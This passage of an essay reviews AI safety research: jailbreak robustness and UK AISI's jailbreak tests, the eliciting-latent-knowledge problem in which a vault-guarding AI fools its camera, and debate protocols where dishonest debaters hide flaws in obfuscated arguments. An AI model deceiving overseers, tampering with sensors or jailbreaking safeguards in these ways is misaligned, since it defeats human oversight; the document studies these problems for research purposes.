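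They also found that some of the benchmark's altered test pictures were invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the object named by their label. Their best model mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 pictures. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label these too, and 727 turned out to be invalid. Some seemed to show a different object, and most people gave them the label that the benchmark marks as wrong. Removing the invalid pictures raises the record accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

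Three people from the same team are a small sample, and the attack was designed to fool the network rather than them. The study still gives good reason to think a perfect score is impossible. The limit of 8 steps was supposed to guarantee that a picture's true label stayed the same, but it apparently fails to do so for about 7% of the test pictures.

Researchers can also use the computing power when a model answers, by letting it reason for longer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes robustness on CIFAR-10 as still unsolved. It cites a test in which images made to mislead a different model fooled an OpenAI reasoning model 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested.

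### Why language models made the problem harder

While progress on images slowed, much of the field moved on to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this shift made the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warn that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress. Two of the four authors work at the AI developer Anthropic and two at the university ETH Zurich. They examine six areas, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden.

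The problem is hard to define, first because "harmful" has no formal meaning. Even people have trouble judging whether a model's instructions for building a bomb would work, unless they are experts. It is also unclear what limit to place on the attacker. With pictures, researchers limit the size of a change because a large enough change could turn a cat into a dog. But a forbidden answer is forbidden whatever the user typed, so there is no natural limit on which inputs researchers should consider. Someone who has a copy of the model can also retrain it.

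Deleting knowledge from a model has become harder to define. The original task was to make a classifier behave as if it had never seen one particular training example, and exact solutions to that exist. With language models, developers want to remove a whole subject, such as how to make biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology, and nobody can say precisely where the boundary is.

Adversarial training depends on a search that reliably finds bad inputs. This search is hard in text because words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts the way colours can, and because no loss function captures harm. According to Rando and colleagues, people still find failures that automated searches miss. Developers can therefore train a model against known failures, but they have little idea how close these are to the worst case.

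Evaluation is harder for the same reasons. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing every harmful answer the judge misses. A model that refuses all requests would also look safe, so evaluators have to measure usefulness too, across an open-ended range of tasks. Companies also update many leading systems without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

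Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the field has just moved from a toy problem to the real one. That seems largely right, but it doesn't show that the real problem is tractable. They also consider the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors on images, because some outputs are wrong in every context. They answer that the same dangerous information can take many forms, so "never produce this" remains hard to specify or test.

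The most important disagreement is about what counts as progress. Newer models are generally harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept this, but attribute it to fewer failures in typical cases and think worst-case security has barely improved. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also cites evidence that larger language models aren't consistently more robust.

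### Safeguards that raise the attacker's cost

A company that offers a model to the public may not need worst-case security. It can add filters and monitoring so that misuse takes more skill and time than most people will spend. On this view, the right measure is how much effort a successful attack takes.

UK AISI, which has tested leading systems since November 2023, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a range of harmful requests. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the time had risen from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports the increase only for certain models and categories of request, and adds that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

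A test in spring 2026 had a similar result. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyberattack request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

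These figures are good evidence that safeguards can deter casual misuse. They are much weaker evidence that safeguards can stop a determined group, which could easily spare six hours of expert work. Somebody who finds a universal jailbreak can also share it, so that others can use it with almost no effort. The benefit of making jailbreaks harder to find therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices a new one and blocks it. Like robust accuracy, the number of hours is an upper bound, since a more skilled team might have needed less time.

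Rando and colleagues agree that layered safeguards have clearly protected users. But they worry that outside researchers can't examine the layers rigorously, because they are complex and often secret, and that weaknesses may stay hidden until someone exploits them.

The same results can justify very different ratings of tractability. A fortyfold increase in the effort an attack takes is impressive progress for a few years' work, but expert attackers still succeeded every time, so there has been no progress in keeping them out. The experts surveyed in 2025 gave defence against jailbreaks a middling score for tractability, which could reflect either standard or both. Effort is probably the better measure for fraud or spam, where each attack does limited harm, but a single success may matter more than the average when the attacker wants help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

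### Whether the measured problem was the right one

Robust accuracy was a good measure because it showed that many published defences didn't work and let outsiders see when progress was slowing. Open Philanthropy needed a panel of reviewers to judge MIRI's theoretical results and was still unsure afterwards, whereas a funder could have judged progress on image robustness mostly from a table. But having a good measure didn't solve the problem, and after a decade of steady optimisation the best classifier still misclassifies about a quarter of the altered pictures in a very simple dataset.

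The value of a perfect solution is also uncertain. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient, since a real attacker has no reason to stay within 8 steps per colour value. Researchers chose that limit because it made the problem precise. A more realistic limit would have made it much harder to compare defences or to notice that so many had failed.

Rando and colleagues nevertheless want more problems of this kind. They recommend that a paper either demonstrate a real security risk, in which case a loose definition of harm is acceptable, or advance scientific understanding by studying a formal, well-defined subproblem. They argue that if researchers can't make progress on carefully limited problems, there is little hope for the broader ones.

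That argument is convincing for guarantees against every possible attack. Anyone who promises such a guarantee for a language model should have to explain why the method hasn't worked on CIFAR-10 images. The argument is weaker for safeguards meant to make attacks harder, which have improved even though the image problem remains unsolved. Developers can add filters, monitor accounts and repair weaknesses as they find them, and the CIFAR-10 score doesn't measure the effect of these defenses.

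## Eliciting latent knowledge: a problem rated important and hard to start on

Researchers can score an image classifier because people know what the pictures show. But they expect to build AI systems whose plans are too complicated for anyone to check, even though the systems have worked out what will happen. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting such a system to report what it has worked out. The experts surveyed in 2025 rated the problem 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability.

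*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that then consisted of Christiano and Xu. Christiano had reviewed MIRI's work in 2016.

### The guarded diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI operates it. The AI contains a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

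Some action sequences produce good footage without keeping the diamond safe. They might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so it keeps showing the diamond after a thief has stolen it. A person watching the footage would notice nothing wrong. But the predictor almost certainly had to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict that footage. The owner wants to learn this latent knowledge.

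More cameras help only until the AI finds a way to fool them all. Christiano and colleagues did not want the diamond's safety to depend on people staying ahead of a system that is, in effect, searching for ways to deceive them.

### Two reporters with the same score

The starting point is to add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People can train the reporter only on easy cases, where they know the right answers, and hope that it stays honest on the hard ones, where they don't.

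Unfortunately, at least two very different reporters would do well on the easy cases:

- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The predictor may have no entry for "the diamond's location", only a record of what is at each point in space. The translator would then look for the diamond among those points and convert its coordinates into "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag".
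- The *human simulator* ignores all this. It works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

The table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond.

| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No | Yes |
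| A weak AI tampers with the camera clumsily during a theft | No | No | No | Yes |
| A strong AI swaps in a perfect fake | No | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters give the same answers in every training case, so they have the same loss, and nothing in the data favours the honest one. They differ only in the last case. If someone included that case in training by mistake, the human labeller would mark it "yes", and training would penalise the direct translator for answering correctly.

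More data of the same kind therefore doesn't help. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a person's.

### Judging a method by its worst case

ARC assesses ideas with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a situation in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder can object that the situation contradicts itself or could not occur. If the objection fails, the builder has to find another method.

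In one round, the builder suggests that a person should operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage truthfully. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9. An observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90, and concludes that the camera is working properly. A reporter that copies the observer's conclusion gets the answer wrong, so the training no longer rewards it.

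The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter answers every training question correctly, but will still be wrong when a strong AI uses a trick that no person would understand. Christiano and colleagues also considered debate, other forms of AI assistance, and training penalties meant to favour the direct translator, and found a counterexample to each.

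The breaker only needs to describe a plausible case, even an unlikely one, in which the model understood the question, gave a clearly wrong answer, and had the information to know it was wrong. A method counts as a success only when nobody can think of such a case, and it would still need testing in practice.

Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, gives several reasons for setting such a high bar. Thinking of one way a method could fail is usually quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, so a researcher can try many ideas in a short time. Simple imaginary cases are enough, and nobody has to know what future AI will look like. By the usual criteria for tractability, the game offers fast feedback and needs no test system. Another reason is safety, since a method that depends on people catching an AI's mistakes may stop working soon after the AI surpasses them, leaving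 little time to find a replacement.

Christiano guessed he had a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of serious failure. He based this partly on theoretical computer science, where he thinks people can surprisingly often either solve a problem or explain why they can't. If he failed, he expected to find some simple cases that showed what makes alignment hard.

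The game can rule out methods that would work in practice. A method could produce an honest reporter for every network anyone will ever train and still lose because the breaker has imagined a network that defeats it. The Alignment Research Center accepts this drawback, and says on its website that it may completely miss strategies that depend on the structure of realistic models. Christiano responds that real networks will probably do some simple reasoning among much else, and he doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning.

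That is a good answer to someone who can't say why their method should work. It is less convincing against a method that depends on which reporter training tends to find, because researchers can only learn that by experimenting on real networks.

The game also has no independent way to settle what counts as "plausible", since the word has no exact definition. One of Christiano's own counterexamples involved an AI that simulated the world atom by atom. He then noticed that this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But he kept the objection because he concluded that a less extreme version raised the same difficulty. Another researcher might have judged it implausible. Readers of the essay pointed out that a strict standard of plausibility makes the method resemble ordinary careful engineering, while a loose one comes close to requiring that failure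 be physically impossible.

### The prize contest

Christiano and colleagues expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Early that year, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered the public $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies that could handle all the counterexamples known at the time.

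The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that the first round of its contest drew 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and none came close to the advertised maximum. ARC ran the contest largely to find people to hire, so the number of prizes is weak evidence of how much progress the entries made.

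None of the entries solved the problem, but the discussion showed where the difficulty lies. One contestant suggested training many reporters and picking out the honest one afterwards. This only helps if someone can tell which one is honest, and anyone who could describe how to tell would hardly need the extra reporters, because they could build that test into the training. The contestant hoped that the direct translator would stand out as unusual. But a human simulator can be altered in a vast number of ways to behave differently on unfamiliar cases, so unusual behaviour doesn't show that a reporter is honest.

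People in the contest came up with 197 things to try within about two months, so they could find ways to start on the problem. The difficulty was that defeating one counterexample seldom made the next one easier to defeat. John Wentworth's criticism of the field includes a story about a researcher who gives up on this problem.

### Heuristic arguments

ARC next looked for a mathematical account of what it means to explain a model's behaviour. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, the default assumption that two quantities are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Mathematicians rely on this assumption when they argue that an unproved statement is probably true. ARC calls such reasoning a heuristic argument.

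Filan (2023), in an interview with Xu, discusses how this might help with the diamond example. In the training cases, the camera shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of it. If researchers could state that explanation in terms of the predictor's internal calculations, they could check whether it also accounts for a new case. If the camera shows a diamond for some other reason, such as a fake, the explanation fails and the system raises an alarm. This approach, which the Center calls mechanistic anomaly detection, would remove the need to train an honest reporter.

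A problem about whole numbers shows how a heuristic argument differs from ordinary sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* considers what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors. To use invented figures, suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 520 do. Sampling then gives an estimate of 52%, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones.

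A heuristic argument starts from the presumption that even and odd are equally likely, and that one number's result says nothing about another's. The 1,000 results then count only for themselves. There are 40 more evens than odds among them, so the estimate is

½ + 40 ÷ (2 × 2³⁰)

or about 50.000002%. This could be badly wrong if the presumption of independence is wrong. In that case, ARC believes, there will be some reason for the pattern that one can add to the argument. It wants to treat AI models the same way, because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that anyone has sampled.

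### Estimating what a network does without running it

The Center turned this into a narrower conjecture, the matching sampling principle. For any type of network, some method should be able to estimate average behaviour from the weights, without relying on sample inputs, at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. Accuracy here is averaged over networks with random weights. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team reached this conjecture after first trying to estimate the probability of rare outputs. It found that methods that use a model's internals beat naive sampling, then moved to simpler networks with random weights. In 2025 the Center reported methods that compete with sampling on several problems about products of random quantities.

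The most complete result so far comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next. The task is to find a particular network's average output when its inputs are random numbers from a bell curve. Sampling would run the network on many inputs and take the mean. Wu and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

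1. Describe the distribution of the inputs by a few statistics. These are the averages, the covariances (which measure how pairs of values vary together), and sometimes further terms that measure departures from a bell curve.
2. Use the weights of the first layer to calculate the same statistics for that layer's output.
3. Repeat for each layer until the last, and read off the average.

For a network with n units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to keep the mean squared error within ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, but the team tested the algorithm on ReLU networks, a standard design.

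Each layer in these tests had 256 units. With two hidden layers, the algorithm's error was around 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling, although the theory implies that it would again be more accurate on wider networks. The comparison counts operations, not running time, and the current code spends most of its running time on minor steps.

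The advantage is clearest for rare events, which matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output exceeds a threshold, using about as much computing as 5,695 sample runs. An event with a probability of 1 in 570,000 has only about a 1% chance of occurring even once in that many runs, so sampling would almost always put its probability at zero. For events that rare, the algorithm's typical error was less than 30% of the true probability.

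This is impressive, but it is far from solving the diamond problem. The networks in the main experiments have random weights, so they have learned nothing, whereas the vault's predictor is dangerous because of what it has learned. Wu and colleagues did use the method to train a tiny network to copy another, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because the guarantees don't cover networks that are already partly trained.

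ARC hopes to watch a model during training, record each new piece of structure as it forms, and use the record to correct the estimates. But *A Mike's-Eye View* says that the team does not fully understand any non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Anomaly detection, which was supposed to connect the theory to the diamond, is mostly on hold because nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

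The random-network problems are much more tractable than the original 2021 question. A proof or a measurement can settle them, and ARC can give separate parts to academics who already know the relevant mathematics. But Cotton-Barratt's warning about separable problems applies here, because nearly all the difficulty may lie in going from random to trained networks.

### Tests with known answers

Other researchers studied the problem empirically by building models that give false answers to questions whose true answers the experimenters know. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, a study by the research group EleutherAI, introduced twelve datasets and a matching set of language models trained to make systematic errors when, and only when, the word "Bob" appears in the prompt. A model can therefore contain the information needed for the right answer while giving the wrong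 one.

They then trained linear probes. A probe multiplies each number inside one layer of the network by a weight and adds up the results to score whether a statement is true. The probes usually tracked the right answer even when the model's output was wrong, especially in the middle layers. The best method compared the model's internal activity on pairs of contrasting prompts. Including "Bob" made true and false statements harder to tell apart, and this method recovered 89% of the loss. If the measure of how well they could be told apart fell from 90 to 40, for example, the probe would bring it back up to about 84.

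This result seems to favour the direct translator, since a simple probe could have followed the model's false answers and mostly didn't. The breaker in ARC's game could reply that the test is too easy, because the experimenters introduced the errors themselves, tied them to a single word, and could check every answer. None of this holds for a system that knows things people don't, and a probe that works today might become a human simulator there. Still, the experiment provides evidence about what training tends to find in real networks, which the worst-case method leaves out. Researchers can also look inside models with other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activity into recognisable concepts.

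### Proof, experiment and the time available

Sceptics of the theoretical route point out that almost all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often guided by intuition and crude tricks, and they expect the same of alignment. One critic praised Christiano's earlier ideas, including his statement of this problem, but saw the work on heuristic arguments as an attempt to solve alignment with elaborate proofs. The critic preferred to use theory to pick methods that don't depend on human supervision, and then test them on current models. Probes for latent knowledge are a good example of such methods.

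In 2021 Christiano put the chance that no big theoretical insights were coming at perhaps 50%, so he wanted theoretical and experimental work to go on at the same time. He has never claimed that theory could replace experiments, and he expected applied work to end up costing far more than theory even if the theory succeeded. Another researcher at ARC defends a more modest aim, a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. Such a theory would probably be useful for something even if ARC's full plan never worked.

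The case for theory now rests mainly on what happens if other methods fail. In *Returning to ARC*, which announced his return to lead the organisation, Christiano (2026) estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Most current research relies on similar assumptions, so much of it could fail together. If it does, he expects people to have months or years to find an alternative in the middle of a crisis, and thinks they would do better if somebody had started earlier.

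He describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, so a search like the one that trains a network could also find the explanation. He gives the second bet less than even odds.

Christiano puts the overall chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. His 2021 estimate of 25–50% was for finding a strategy that looks sound on paper, with no deadline, so the 10% is not a downward revision. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If that is roughly right, it would be a large effect for a small organisation, but the estimate depends on probabilities that nobody can check.

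In reply to a reader, Christiano gave one of the main arguments against his own choice. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle be enough, and that any AI takeover would happen because developers applied them badly. In that case, an extra researcher might do more good by improving those methods than by looking for a replacement. He also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

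## Debate as a method of overseeing stronger models

Christiano and colleagues considered debate as a way to protect the diamond and found a counterexample. Other researchers have continued to work on debate because a method that fails a worst-case test can still be useful. Debate is the best-known proposal for scalable oversight, a field that also includes weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels.

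Nobody can yet test these methods on systems that surpass people at most tasks, so Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people difficult tasks and an unreliable chatbot to consult. The people did substantially better with the chatbot than without it, and better than the chatbot did alone. Bowman and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that scalable oversight would be "tractable to study with present models", which is a weaker claim than saying researchers can solve the problem.

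### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game:

1. Two copies of a model see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which copy gave the most true and useful information.
4. One copy's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from helping the other to mislead the judge.

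Developers need the debates only for training. Afterwards, a user can ask the model a question and take its opening answer.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side can add anything that would change the judge's mind.

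The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. But if both debaters always choose their strongest reply, the one line of argument they follow is evidence of how the other lines would have gone. Similarly, a beginner at Go can't assess the moves of two professionals, but can count the score at the end and see who is probably the better player.

The method depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to show for which judges and questions this is true.

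Debate met most of the usual criteria for tractability in 2018. Theorists could analyse it as a mathematical game straight away. Experimenters could start before models were able to hold a conversation, by having people play the debaters or simple programs argue about pictures. Irving and colleagues' original paper contained both a theorem and a first experiment.

### What a judge can settle with short checks

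The theorem concerns a judge who can do only short calculations, whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, this judge can answer only fairly easy questions. With one AI to propose solutions, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check once found, such as whether a very large sudoku has a solution. With two debaters and enough rounds, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation took longer than the age of the universe.

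Counting prime numbers shows how a judge can replace one enormous check with a few small ones. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice claims there are 173. She must then say how many are in each half of the range (the true figures are 97 and 75). To reach 173, she has to misstate at least one of them, for example by claiming 76 in the upper half. Bob points to that half, and Alice has to split it again. After ten splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. Before that, the judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up. A hundred splits would be enough for the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, a range with far too many numbers for any computer to check one by one.

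The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- Both debaters play perfectly, however much computing that takes. Bob has to know the true count in every range, or he can't tell which half contains the lie.
- The judge makes no mistakes in the final check. People make many, and tend to accept bad arguments for things they already believe.
- The question breaks down into steps the judge can check.

Applying the theorem to AI also requires training to find the best strategies, and Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees this. They described the theorem as an analogy for debates in front of people. The theorem shows that a weak judge does not in principle limit what debate can settle, but it gives no estimate of how well real debates would work.

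### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

By 2020 Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano had tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, using physics problems too hard for the judges. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters used an ambiguous word and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The new rules let the opponent expose inconsistent meanings by questioning the debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

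In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that they had found no debate rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with a long series of steps, and neither side can tell which step is wrong.

Alice can use elementary logic to hide the flaw in an argument for a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false and that nobody can easily settle, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, but Bob can't tell which without settling A. She then splits each assertion into two in a similar way, so that one of four is false, then one of eight. After ten rounds, her argument has 1,024 steps, only one of which is false.

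Bob knows the conclusion is false, so he knows the argument contains a bad step, but his chance of guessing which one is 1 in 1,024. A judge who checked 100 steps at random would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. An honest argument with 1,024 true steps would look much the same, and a dishonest opponent could insist, as Bob does, that it contains an error somewhere.

Judges might learn to distrust arguments as artificial as this one. But Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and they saw no general way to tell these from honest ones.

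This undermined much of the original hope that debaters could show a huge argument was sound by exploring only a small part of it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough for the debaters to find any flaw by searching, or robust enough that its conclusion would hold unless many steps were wrong. Debate could still handle arguments too long for an unaided person, but they thought many important decisions had no supporting argument of either kind. Debate now looked less likely to be a complete solution, though theorists had a precise obstacle to work on.

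### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces rules under which an honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computing, even against a dishonest one who uses exponentially more. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. For a large program, that would mean explaining why every piece of the code works.

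*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. If Alice is right, her reward is proportional to Bob's error.

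Suppose Alice offers 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob had to find it. Now he can give each subclaim a probability of 99%. Whichever one Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's figure is off by only one percentage point and she gains very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. The estimator needs an amount of computation comparable to the prover's if each claim has only a few parts. But their bound on that computation rises at least eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so Alice would have to spread the 100 subclaims over several rounds.

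A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a sound argument. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion depends on every one of them. Bob can rate each one 99% likely to be true and still maintain that one of them is false, which would make the conclusion false. For any given subclaim, Alice can show only that his rating is one percentage point too low.

An honest prover is therefore sure of doing well only if she can find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. If an argument has 100 steps and all are necessary, ρ is 100, so with a 1% chance of error in each step, the conclusion's chance of being wrong can be as high as 100%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two thirds of them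 do. There ρ is 4, so a 1% chance of error about each study gives at most a 4% chance that the claim about the majority is wrong.

An unstable argument makes the method less useful but not less safe, because the method may reject a true claim but an honest estimator can still defeat a false one. The method also requires that the prover can answer all her own subquestions and that training finds the strategies the theorem proves exist. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which a revision dated July 2026 corrects with a new definition of stability.

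The protocol partly solves the problem of obfuscation, because a dishonest prover can no longer win by hiding a flaw. But it also prevents honest provers from using delicate arguments, including any mathematical proof that fails if a single step is wrong. Nobody yet knows how many of the questions that matter for AI safety have stable arguments.

### Experiments in which the debaters know more

In 2018, experimenters had no general-purpose AI more capable than a human judge, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, which stood in for greater ability. The debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit. Each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and they took turns showing the judge single pixels. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time.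 When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

In most later studies, the debaters read a long passage and argue about a question on it, while the judge sees only the parts of the passage they quote. In early experiments of this kind, with human debaters and only one or two turns each, debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported more success with skilled human debaters. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, against 74% after consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. The causes of the errors suggest that the gap would widen with better experts. Mistakes by the honest debater caused 46% of the errors in debates, and a more skilled debater would make fewer of them. In consultancy, 52%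 of the errors came from the expert obscuring relevant evidence, which a more skilled expert would do better. However, debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) then reported that debate helped with stronger models as debaters, and helped more after the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive.

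### Experiments in which the judge sees everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether these gains depended on the hidden text. They used a language model as the judge on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions per task. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave it little or no advantage over answering alone.

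When the consultant could choose its own side, the judge believed it equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debate, the judge accepted a debater's wrong choice less often, so training on the judge's verdicts would reward fewer wrong answers.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines what determines whether debate helps when no information is hidden. One model solved a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The table gives the change in score compared with consultancy in which the solver defends its own answer. The 100-point score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

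| Task | Debater (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

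A bigger gap in problem-solving ability doesn't guarantee that debate will help, since the coding pair with the biggest gap gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Rebuttals added nothing, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique. This explanation is only a promising hypothesis because it rests on five pairs, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

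Debate did less well in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), where a cooperative procedure for settling disagreements beat it in 10 of 12 conditions with weak judges. The comparison isn't quite fair to debate, because debaters are made to compete mainly to stop dishonest models from colluding, and a test with ordinary models may not involve any collusion.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. Judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single advocate made no significant difference. The gain is encouraging, but the final accuracy was only 7.6 percentage points above what guessing would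 give. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Debate had less room to help these models than the human judges, because the models could already answer most of the questions correctly.

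Truth may have little advantage when a model argues without an opponent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models talking one to one with people were equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims if people had little confidence in their own answer. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. If that is typical, the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie depends almost entirely on how good the refutation is.

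### Training models on debates

Nearly all these experiments used models that had not been trained to win debates, although the proposal is to use debate for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. They based the reward on the judge's opinion and used the correct answers only to evaluate the results.

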